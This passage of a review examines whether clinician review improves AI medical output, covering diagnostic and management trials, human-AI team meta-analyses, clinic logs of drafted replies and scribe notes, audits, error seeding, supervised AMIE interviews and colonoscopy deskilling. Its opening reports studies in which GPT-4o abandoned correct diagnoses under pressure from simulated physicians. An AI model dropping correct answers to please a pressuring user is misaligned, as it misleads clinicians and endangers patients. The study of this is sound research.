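Most of these studies used scripted clinicians, and the results can depend heavily on the script. In Xiao's study, GPT-4o abandoned 96.2% of its correct answers after three turns of escalating pressure from a simulated chief of medicine. When Zhu and colleagues had a senior physician repeat the same objection for ten turns, GPT-4o changed only 8.3% of its correct answers. Neither figure predicts how often a model would give in to an actual consultant. The arguments in Lopez's study were also shorter and better organized than clinicians' messages often are.

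To check their results against real input, Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the diagnoses and next steps that 28 clinicians had submitted in the earlier trial of AI as a diagnostic partner. Of the 92 submissions, 25 contained neither the correct diagnosis nor the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 61% of its runs with these flawed submissions and 96% without them.

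Nearly all of that loss came from one case, in which the share fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. In three of the other four cases with flawed submissions, GPT-4o always found the correct diagnosis. Real clinical reasoning can therefore mislead a model severely, but six cases are too few to show how often it does.

The published cases have a different weakness, because they may have been in the models' training data. Lopez and colleagues found no consistent advantage for older cases across models. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, misleading input did not reduce accuracy on cases published before its training data ended. On later cases, the share of runs with the correct diagnosis fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. The study may therefore understate how easily a clinician could mislead this model about a new patient.

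In these simulations, no clinician read the model's reply and decided what to do. A physician might notice that the model had repeated the plan for steroids, or might take the repetition as confirmation and start treatment. Measuring how clinicians respond would require a trial in which they receive either an independent answer or an answer the model wrote after seeing theirs, without knowing which they received.

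## Comparisons of AI output before and after clinician review

Researchers can test whether clinician review improves a model's drafts by scoring the clinician alone, the model alone and the two together on the same cases. Most studies don't score the model alone, so they can show that AI helps clinicians but can't show whether review makes the AI's answers better.

### GPT-4 with and without a physician

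Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, scored all three. In late 2023, they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders used the same scoring scheme as in Qazi's later trials.

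Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% CI −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% CI 2 to 30). The second interval is wide partly because GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each.

The physicians never saw the answers that scored 92%, so their own score of 76% does not show that they made those answers worse. The researchers got the 92% answers by entering the full case with a prompt they had refined over several rounds. The physicians typed their own questions and had no training in prompting. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the trial did not test this explanation or others, such as physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their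 first impression.

Goh and colleagues also warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already collected and summarized the facts in each vignette, which is a large part of diagnosis.

### Later trials

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial of 92 physicians who made treatment decisions in five cases with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, and took about two minutes longer per case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI suggestions raised the share of consultations with the correct diagnosis among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%, after adjustment.

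These trials show more benefit to physicians than Goh's first one did. *AI Consilium* cites 2026 meta-analyses that also found an average benefit for several diagnostic outcomes, although with substantial risks of bias. There is less evidence that physicians with AI outperform the AI alone. Everett and colleagues, who built their diagnostic partner in response to Goh's result, found no significant difference between the two. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports mean scores of 33.8 for AI alone, 33.6 for physicians with AI and 29.0 for physicians alone, but on only five cases.

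Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with a newer model in *First, do NOHARM*, whose updated version includes results from 2026. They built 100 cases from written questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, specialists rated how much good or harm each of many possible actions would do. The final score falls when a plan leaves out an appropriate action or includes an inappropriate one, and errors that could cause severe harm lower it most.

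In the randomized part, 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but those who used it still scored below leading models without physician input.

The chat transcripts help explain the gap. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans, and the physicians thought of appropriate actions that it had not suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those chats. The physicians therefore contributed useful actions of their own, but lost more points by ignoring good advice. They used the model only briefly, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case.

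### Physicians editing answers from older and newer models

OpenAI tested editing more directly in HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores answers in health conversations. Physicians tried to improve answers from older and newer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in tests from September 2024, physicians improved the older models' answers, and physicians working unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians.

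The break-even condition for review implies a change in this direction as drafts improve. Both generations of models are now old, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much physicians could improve a current model's answers.

OpenAI designed the test and supplied the models. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with doctors' judgments and found that they agreed about as much as two doctors agree with each other. GPT-4.1 could still score answers in its own style slightly higher, which could matter when an edit changes only a sentence or two.

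The scoring criteria may also have put editors at a disadvantage. HealthBench's criteria, of which there are about 48,000, cover completeness and communication as well as accuracy, so a physician who shortens an answer can lose points for removing details. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski relays a complaint from OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, that the scores depend largely on arbitrary choices of style. OpenEvidence has a stake in the dispute, since general-purpose models had just beaten specialist tools like its own on several benchmarks.

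Wu's trial is a useful check because university researchers ran it and compared graders from different developers. But its physicians wrote their own plans with a chatbot's help, so it did not repeat OpenAI's editing experiment.

### When a combination beats the better partner

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

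People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern. The AI was 73% accurate on both.

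| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, the AI's advice helped people a great deal, but they overruled it too often when it was right.

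Choosing the better partner by measured score slightly overstates that partner's performance, because luck partly determines which one scores higher. This could exaggerate the losses, but it cannot explain the gains when people were the stronger partner.

The average may not apply to drafted replies. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and these showed a loss (g = −0.27). For tasks that involved creating content, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = 0.19, −0.09 to 0.48). Editing a reply involves both kinds of task, since the clinician decides what advice to give and writes text.

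In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract results. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for AI alone. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents could have affected the estimates.

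### The argument that a weaker reviewer lowers quality

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in a JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects its output will probably make it worse. They reasoned that a reviewer who is less accurate than the model will often mistake a right answer for a wrong one. They expect AI working alone to be ready for some, perhaps many, medical tasks by 2030.

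*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites the 2024 meta-analysis and research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The article also cites chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers by 2017. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

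*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a study, presented by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but using it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. A review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that clinicians using AI rarely did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone.

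Wu and colleagues found something similar when they used an AI model instead of a human to revise another model's plan. Revision did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model making the final revision. A weak reviewer can therefore lower quality even without fatigue or distrust of computers.

A clinician who is less accurate than a model can still improve its output, because only the answers the clinician changes affect the result. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, while a clinician working alone would be right in 750. The clinician changes only 50 of the model's answers, 40 of which were wrong. Of those 40, the clinician corrects 25 and replaces 15 with other wrong answers. The other ten were right and become wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5% because the clinician corrects more answers than they spoil.

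Working together is more likely to improve accuracy when the partners make different mistakes. In Wu's study, teams of models from different developers did better than models reviewing their own work. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that combining human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results, and analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to humans and AI models making different errors. Unlike ordinary review, a rule for combining separate opinions need not give the weaker partner the final decision.

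### What clinicians know and what graders reward

A clinician may also have information the model lacks. The model might be better at recalling drug interactions, but if it isn't given the fact that a patient takes a blood thinner, it may recommend ibuprofen, and a clinician who knows about the blood thinner can correct that advice. Clinicians can examine the patient, read the rest of the record, and know what the local hospital offers and what the patient wants. Sharma and colleagues found that adapting answers to local practice and patients' expectations was one of the main forms of editing.

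Most of the evidence for the weaker-reviewer argument comes from tests in which clinicians could not use their private knowledge, which might help them in a clinic. In Goh's trial, the physicians and GPT-4 received the same vignettes. Wu and colleagues added details to their cases so that nobody would need to look at a chart.

Real practice also makes the model's task harder. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarizes a report by Stanford and Harvard researchers on the previous year's studies, which found that models did worse when they had to ask questions, work with incomplete information or revise a decision. The report cites a review of more than 500 studies, of which only 5% used real patient data. It also says that AI has helped most consistently when supporting clinicians, but several of its examples compare clinicians who used AI with clinicians who did not. Those comparisons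 do not show that clinicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

The clearest example of useful editing comes from intensive care. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts revised by physicians, compared with 64.6% for text written by physicians alone and 53.3% for unedited AI text. Unedited AI text did not rate higher than the physicians' own text, so the result fits Vaccaro's pattern. The study used invented scenarios at one hospital, but it compared drafts with their revised versions.

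One argument for clinician review is that clinicians may have information the model lacks. Better software could weaken this argument, because a hospital can give the model some of that information, such as the medication list. But the hospital cannot supply an examination finding or a patient's wish that nobody has written down.

Another objection is that graders reward completeness more than judgment. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) reports average quality ratings of 4.37 out of 5 for an AI system's diabetes advice and 3.58 for clinicians' advice, but the answers differed markedly in length. A clinician may leave something out because it is obvious or can wait until the next visit. Some of the edits that lowered diagnostic ratings in the g-AMIE study may have been cuts of this kind.

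Wu's scoring has the same weakness. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which generalists may not have considered part of the question. The researchers also used eight language models to draw up the list of possible actions, so a physician's good but unusual idea may not have been on it.

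However, completeness sometimes matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues counted an omission as severe only if all three raters gave it the highest harm rating, and such omissions made up most of the severe errors in the AI systems' own advice. A physician's shorter plan doesn't show better judgment if it leaves out an urgent test. The scores don't show how much of the gap between physicians and models comes from omissions like these and how much from harmless brevity.

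### Reviewing every draft or only some

If review helps with some drafts and harms others, a clinic could review only the drafts likely to benefit. Rajpurkar proposes letting AI handle the X-rays it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's output only when they were unsure. In his team's study, confident AI advice helped uncertain clinicians most, while uncertain advice made performance worse.

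Reviewing everything also takes a lot of work. The physicians in Zhang's study of reports on chronic disease changed only about 8% of the text but still had to check all of it. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move toward auditing AI output, because these systems produce too much for people to review case by case.

The reviewer from the earlier example corrects 30% of erroneous drafts and introduces errors into 1% of correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and software flags 200 drafts, including 30 of the 50 with errors.

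| Drafts reviewed | Corrected | Spoiled | Erroneous after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 15 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
| 200 chosen at random | 3 | 1.9 | 48.9 |
| 200 flagged | 9 | 1.7 | 42.7 |
| 200 flagged, with 60% of errors corrected | 18 | 1.7 | 33.7 |

Reviewing only the flagged drafts leaves slightly fewer errors than reviewing all of them and requires a fifth of the reading. The unflagged drafts have an error rate of 2.5%, below this reviewer's break-even point of 3.2%, so reviewing them introduces more errors than it corrects. The benefit is larger if the reviewer spends the time saved checking the flagged drafts more carefully, as in the last row.

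These results depend on how well the flag identifies drafts with errors. If the flag were disagreement between a model's repeated answers, and it performed as well as in the best of the tests described earlier, about two-thirds of the errors would be in the more doubtful half of the drafts. Reviewing only that half would leave about 44.7 errors, almost the same as reviewing every draft. It would halve the reading, but about a third of the errors would reach patients in drafts that no one had reviewed.

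Some AI systems withhold advice when their confidence is low. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care in which the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had selected simple complaints. The doctors who rated the remaining recommendations knew which came from the AI, so their ratings are weak evidence that those cases did not need clinician review.

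Another option is to divide the work by task instead of by confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments before mid-2023 that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few for a clear result. In their 2026 analysis, human-AI teams with some division of labor scored higher, relative to the better partner alone, than teams without it (p = 0.031), though the studies may have differed in other ways. A clinic might let a model explain how to prepare for a routine test but have a clinician write any advice about stopping a drug.

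Clinics would still need to check a sample of the unreviewed drafts. If an audit of 300 such drafts found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that when rare errors have very serious consequences, keeping a person in the process may be worthwhile even if average accuracy falls, provided that the person prevents some of those errors.

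## Records from clinics: editing, time and skill

Clinics that use AI drafts have software that logs which drafts clinicians open, how much text they change and how long they take. Unlike test cases, these records come from the care of real patients on ordinary working days.

### Stanford's pilot in 2023

Garcia and colleagues analyzed the logs of 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology during Stanford's pilot. They compared 35 days in July and August 2023, when drafts were available, with the 35 days before. The clinicians replied to 12,844 messages during the pilot, 75% of which had a draft. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. Use ranged from 44% among primary care pharmacists to 11% among primary care nurses.

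Clinicians who answered many messages seem to have used drafts less often. The average of clinicians' individual usage rates was 20%, but they used a mean of 8.6 of the 59.4 drafts available, or about 14%.

The drafts did not noticeably change how long clinicians took. Average read time went from 113 to 118 seconds and average write time from 147 to 150 seconds, and neither change was statistically significant. But this was a weak test of whether a draft saves time when someone uses it, because only about 11% of all replies started from one. If each of those drafts had saved a minute, the average time per reply would have fallen by only about 6.5 seconds. The measured time rose by 11.8 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval (calculated from the reported spread) of about −6 to +29 seconds.

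Clinicians still reported less strain. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a four-point scale. The drafts probably do not explain all of this, because so few replies used them. Fewer than half the clinicians answered both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group working without drafts, so a quieter month or enthusiasm for a new tool could have contributed.

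### Later records of drafted replies

Epic's pilot has since expanded to many American health systems, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them, and that time savings were inconsistent. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports an evaluation involving 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. Access to drafts was associated with longer read times and longer replies, but not with a change in the time spent replying.

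*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch rollout in which 100 physicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024 and started 58% of them from a draft. By the study's main measure of word overlap between the draft and the sent message, only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept at least 10% of the draft. The table shows median times in seconds. The median total is not the sum of the other two medians.

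| How the reply began | Replies | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, under 10% match | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Draft, at least 10% match | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Physicians who kept part of the draft wrote faster than those who began with a blank reply, but they spent longer reading first, and their total time was not significantly different. Physicians whose final text had little in common with the draft took the longest, perhaps because they read it, tried to repair it and then wrote their own. The physicians chose how to begin, though, so the three groups of messages may have differed in difficulty.

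Some physicians whose replies matched the draft by less than 10% had probably used more of it than that figure suggests. On a second measure of overlap, the replies in this group scored a median of 58%, compared with 16% for replies written from a blank start.

The researchers left out messages with more than ten minutes of reading or six minutes of writing, about 4% in each case, because they assumed that the physician was interrupted. That is reasonable for estimating typical times, but it may have removed the replies for which a physician searched the record or rewrote a bad draft. The researchers concluded that the adoption rate implies safe use, but they did not check the drafts or the final replies for errors, and the physicians in Biro's simulation often sent unsafe drafts.

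Physicians can also dislike drafts that other clinics find helpful. Lee and colleagues report that six primary care clinicians volunteered for the Ohio State pilot and two left early, citing a lack of enthusiasm. The remaining four all voted against adopting the tool, because existing software could do much the same and because reviewing and editing drafts increased their cognitive burden. They had judged the drafts in a spreadsheet, without the patients' charts, and the drafts came from GPT-3.5, an older model than the one used at Stanford, so their experience may be weak evidence about current tools.

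### What the Dartmouth study measured

The largest dataset on drafted replies comes from Dartmouth. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) had models draft replies to past patient messages and estimated how much a clinician would have changed. They did not observe clinicians editing the drafts or measure anyone's time, and the hospital network did not allow them to use their models for live messages. Dartmouth's press release instead describes a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies, and reports that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than they would spend writing.

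The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 primary care patients and their clinicians, dating from January 2020 to September 2024. They set aside about 144,000 to train models and tested the drafts on 700 messages. For 300 messages, they compared the draft with the reply a clinician had sent. For another 300, four experienced nurses wrote the replies they would give with unlimited time. Primary care clinicians wrote replies to the last 100, which were partly synthetic so that the researchers could publish them.

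A small language model, trained for the task, acted as judge:

1. It took each sentence of the clinician's reply and looked for matching content in the draft.
2. A sentence with a match counted as text the clinician could keep (M).
3. A sentence without a match counted as an addition the clinician would have to make (A).
4. Each sentence left over in the draft counted as a deletion (D).

The researchers combined the counts into a score from 0 to 1, which they call edit-F1:

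edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has nine, and one sentence matches. Then M is 1, A is 3 and D is 8, and the score is 2/13, or about 0.15. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as a 15% reduction in editing. But the formula compares the 11 edits this draft needs with the 13 needed to delete all nine sentences and write four new ones, whereas a clinician starting from a blank page would only have to write four sentences.

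In the study's best-known result, the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described what good replies contain, scored 0.26, which the paper and the press release present as a reduction in editing of about a quarter. Its drafts contained about 43% of the content clinicians wanted, but only 20% of the drafts' content was wanted. At those rates, a clinician who wants a ten-sentence reply would write about six sentences instead of ten, but would have to delete about 17. This could save time if deleting is quick, or waste it if the clinician has to read all 21 or so sentences first. Only a measurement of time could settle that. The press release leaves this to future work, and Patient Care Online notes that the release reports no prospectively measured clinician time.

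A low score does not mean a draft is bad, either. For 40 messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and scored each reply as a draft for the others. The replies averaged 0.24, about the same as Gemini's drafts. Two good clinicians can evidently answer the same patient quite differently, and the score counts every difference as an edit.

The study identifies one weakness in the AI drafts that could affect safety. The researchers estimate that 2% of drafts from small models without special prompts or training asked about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. In the press release's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested a change in diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.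 A clinician who edited the dietary advice without considering pregnancy would have missed the draft's main fault.

### Edits to visit notes

Ambient scribes produce similar records. In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The vendor supplied the share of words changed for 960 of these notes. Half of the 960 had 9% or fewer of their words changed, and 143 (14.9%) had no changes, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

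Errors cannot account for most of this editing. Physicians rated a separate sample of 356 notes and reported no quality concerns in 68%. If that sample is typical, at least 53% of all notes were edited even though their physicians found no errors in them (68% minus the 14.9% that nobody edited). Many of the edits probably changed only style or detail.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians mostly added text. Across 248 notes with a median length of 168 words, they added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. Clinicians can fix an omission by adding text, but they have to delete or replace a false statement to remove it. The small number of deletions could mean that the notes contained few false statements or that clinicians overlooked them.

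Scribes may save more time than drafted replies do. Harvey (2026) found that a scribe reduced the time clinicians spent writing notes in the clinic and using the record system outside working hours. The clinicians reported that 84% of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of their content. But in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians found that editing and proofreading canceled out the time saved.

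O'Kane and colleagues note that studies of scribes seldom measure the work of editing. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that few studies compare real drafts with the notes clinicians file. Without that comparison, a hospital knows how many words clinicians changed but not whether they changed the important ones.

### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

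Clinicians make few edits when drafts are good, but also when they approve drafts without checking them. The table compares two invented clinics that each review 1,000 drafts. For simplicity, every edit in both clinics corrects an error.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 20 | 100 |
| Correction rate | 80% | 16% |
| Drafts edited | 16 | 16 |
| Errors that reach patients | 4 | 84 |

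Both clinics have an edit rate of 1.6%, but patients at clinic B receive 21 times as many errors. In the notation used earlier, the log records only the product pc, but a hospital needs to know p and c separately. Real logs are even harder to interpret because they also include edits for style.

The Davis researchers propose tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in physicians' vigilance. A trend is more informative than a single figure. If the share of unedited notes rises steadily while the software stays the same, better drafts are an unlikely explanation. But vendors update their models, and clinicians learn to speak in ways that help the scribe, so the hospital would still need other evidence.

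Requiring clinicians to edit every draft would not help, because a physician could meet that requirement by changing one word without reading the rest. TechTarget reports that UC Davis Health has such a rule, which requires clinicians to check and edit every AI note before filing it.

### Audits, seeded errors and reading time

An audit of unedited drafts would quickly distinguish the two invented clinics. Each clinic has 984 drafts that nobody edited, and four of these contain an error in clinic A (0.4%), compared with 84 in clinic B (8.5%). A second clinician who checked 100 of these drafts from each clinic against the patients' records would expect to find zero or one error in clinic A and eight or nine in clinic B.

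Auditors can overlook the same errors as the first reviewer, especially after reading the same fluent text. They could reduce this risk by deciding what the reply should contain before they open the draft. They should also check some edited drafts, since several physicians in Biro's study edited a draft but left its error in place.

Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a pilot with 63,000 patient encounters. Clinicians rated draft notes on a five-star scale and completed surveys, and two staff members read more than 3,600 of their comments. This feedback can reveal common complaints and errors that clinicians notice, but it cannot replace an audit because it leaves out the errors they miss.

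Seeding, or planting occasional errors in a clinic's real drafts, measures the correction rate directly, as in the simulations. The hospital knows where every seeded error is, so it does not need an auditor to find them. It would still need audits to estimate how many errors the model makes by itself.

The method requires many drafts. If the true correction rate is about one third, a hospital needs about 85 seeded errors to estimate it to within ten percentage points. Seeding an error in one draft in 200 keeps errors rare but requires 17,000 drafts. Stanford's 162 clinicians replied to about 9,600 messages with drafts in five weeks, so a group of that size would take about nine weeks. A typical clinician there would see a seeded error about once every four months, far too rarely to measure that person's vigilance.

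Seeding errors more often would give a faster answer but could make clinicians more watchful than usual. Safety is a bigger concern. The software would have to hold any reply that still contained its seeded error, show the clinician what they had missed, and keep seeded errors out of the permanent record, where another doctor could act on them. None of the deployments described here used this method.

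Time on screen is an easier way to detect drafts that clinicians did not read in full. The emergency department study estimated that reading all of its drafts would take 3.1 hours, which implies a speed of about 240 words per minute. At that speed, a 168-word note takes 42 seconds to read, so a clinician who approves it after ten seconds has almost certainly not read it all. A longer time does not show that the clinician read it.

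Timing data could be more useful alongside logs of which parts of the record the clinician opened. For the woman who asks about ibuprofen while taking a blood thinner, the hospital could check whether the clinician opened her medication list before sending the reply. Opening the list does not prove that the clinician noticed the blood thinner, and some clinicians would remember it without looking. Still, if nobody opens the list before approving advice about drugs, the hospital has good reason to audit those replies.

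### AI interviews under live supervision

Google's AMIE, tested earlier on patient actors, has since interviewed real patients while a physician watched each conversation live. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited patients with upcoming urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Patients typed their answers to the system up to five days before the visit. AMIE then told them which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, what next steps their clinician might want to discuss.

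One of seven specially trained internists watched each chat over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The internist had to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The interaction caused the patient significant emotional distress.
3. The internist saw a potential for clinical harm.
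4. The patient asked to end the session.

The internists stopped none of the 100 completed conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If a share r of conversations warranted a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be (1 − r)^100. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 2.95%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a clinic with 10,000 such conversations a year would need about 295 stops.

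The upper limit on the rate of stops is higher for each model on its own. The researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the system had become slow. With no stops in 50 conversations, the upper limit is about 5.8%.

The internists stopped no conversations, but AMIE could still have made errors. In three conversations, the internist made a remark to the patient during or after the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A rate of three in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. The internists used their own judgment to decide what was potentially harmful, and the researchers did not test how many dangerous statements the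 internists would have missed.

The patients were at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. All the patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether AMIE sends real patients to an emergency department when it should.

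Live supervision also takes a lot of physician time, because a physician has to attend the entire conversation. The clinicians who later saw the patients received the transcript and a summary, which could have served as a second check. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, these clinicians said they had not had a chance to review either. The researchers had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so the problem may be easy to fix. But it shows that a planned review can fail to happen even in a closely managed study.

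### When the AI checks the clinician

In a Nairobi study, AI reviewed clinicians' work instead of clinicians reviewing the AI's. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a test of AI Consult in 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan primary care company. Clinicians saw patients and filled in records as usual. At key points, GPT-4o reviewed the entries and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concerns, yellow gave advice the clinician could ignore, and red marked a possible safety problem the clinician had to look at. The clinician still made the final decision.

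The study compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed records from a random sample of these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These are relative reductions, and many errors remained.

Having AI check clinicians' decisions avoids some of the problems of having clinicians review AI drafts. Clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's, so they are less likely to anchor on the AI's view. If the AI misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, unless the tool has made the clinician less careful. A false alarm can still lead a clinician to change a correct decision, and clinicians can learn to ignore the alarms if false ones are frequent.

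The evidence has limits too. The reviewing physicians judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to document more could make their care look better than it was. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in how many later reported feeling better. Penda also coached its clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that switched it on without coaching might see less benefit. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which made the model.

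The study did not compare this arrangement with clinician review of AI drafts, so the result does not show that it is better. Many hospitals want drafts mainly to save writing, which this arrangement does not do.

### Skill after long use

Bainbridge's concern about operators who get too little practice also applies to clinician review. A doctor who seldom writes a reply or works out a diagnosis unaided could become worse at noticing what a draft is missing. The correction rate could then fall over the years even if the doctor stayed just as attentive.

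The most widely discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible polyps in the live video. It includes only procedures that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

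Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, when they examined patients without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex.

Doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention and searched less actively when it was off. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In the second period, the centers also performed 734 colonoscopies with the software, bringing the total to 1,382, 74% more than in the first. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas with or without AI. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. The later patients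 may have had fewer adenomas to find, although a loss of skill could also lower detection when the software is on.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A change in habits seems more likely, and habits may be easier to reverse. The study did not follow the doctors after they stopped using the software, so it cannot show whether their performance recovered.

A colonoscopist searches a moving image for a few seconds at a time, with software pointing to the target, while a clinician reviewing a draft can reread it, open the record and look up a guideline. Clinicians who review drafts may be most at risk of losing the ability to decide, before reading a draft, what the reply should say, since drafts make that step unnecessary. The Polish study did not test this skill or a similar one.

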